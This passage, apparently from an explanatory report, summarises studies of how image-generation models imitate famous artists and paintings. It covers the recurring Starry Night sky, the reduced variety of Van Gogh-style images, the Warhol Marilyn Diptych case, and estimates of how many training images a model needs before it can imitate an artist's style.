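In a later test with 358 prompts, Xing and colleagues told the models to preserve the requested scene and avoid unsupported substitutions. The swirling sky appeared in 14% to 27% of images from six models, including 16% for GPT-Image-2 and 20% for Nano Banana Pro. The instructions may have lowered the rate, but the scenes also changed between the tests.

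*The Starry Night* also seems to make whole images less varied. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had Stable Diffusion 1.4 repaint 1,500 photographs in Van Gogh's style. The average embedding distance between the repainted images was 0.178, compared with 0.335 between his real works. The choice of photographs explains only part of the gap, because a method trained on his whole body of work reached 0.297 with the same photographs.

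About 74% of the images in Van Gogh's style were close to one of his real paintings by the study's measure, compared with 16% for Marc Chagall and 1% for Pierre-Auguste Renoir. The images in Chagall's and Renoir's styles were also less varied than the real works, but they mostly didn't resemble particular paintings.

Andy Warhol is a more extreme case. Stable Diffusion 2.1 always returned a version of his *Marilyn Diptych* for the prompt "A painting in the style of Warhol", according to *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024). None of these studies compared the results with images made without guidance.

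### How many images a model needs to imitate an artist

A model can imitate an artist far less famous than Van Gogh. In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many training images a model needs before it can imitate an artist. For two sets of 400 artists, they counted each artist's works in the training data and generated 1,000 images in each artist's style. They then sorted the artists by number of works and looked for the first sharp rise in similarity between the generated images and the real art.

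The rise in imitation came at between 208 and 416 images, depending on the model and the set of artists. In a model trained further on new subjects, imitation started at about 250 images. The estimate for art styles is an average and assumes that every image of an artist's work contributes equally. It covers imitation of style, not copies of individual paintings.

Well-known artists are far above this threshold. Klimt has about 34,000 images in the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.1, more than 100 times the threshold of 304 that Verma and colleagues estimate for classical artists in that model. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on a larger, related collection, so a shortage of Klimt's work is unlikely to explain why it didn't produce his painting when prompted with "The Kiss". More likely, the title alone does little to distinguish Klimt's painting from other pictures of a kiss.
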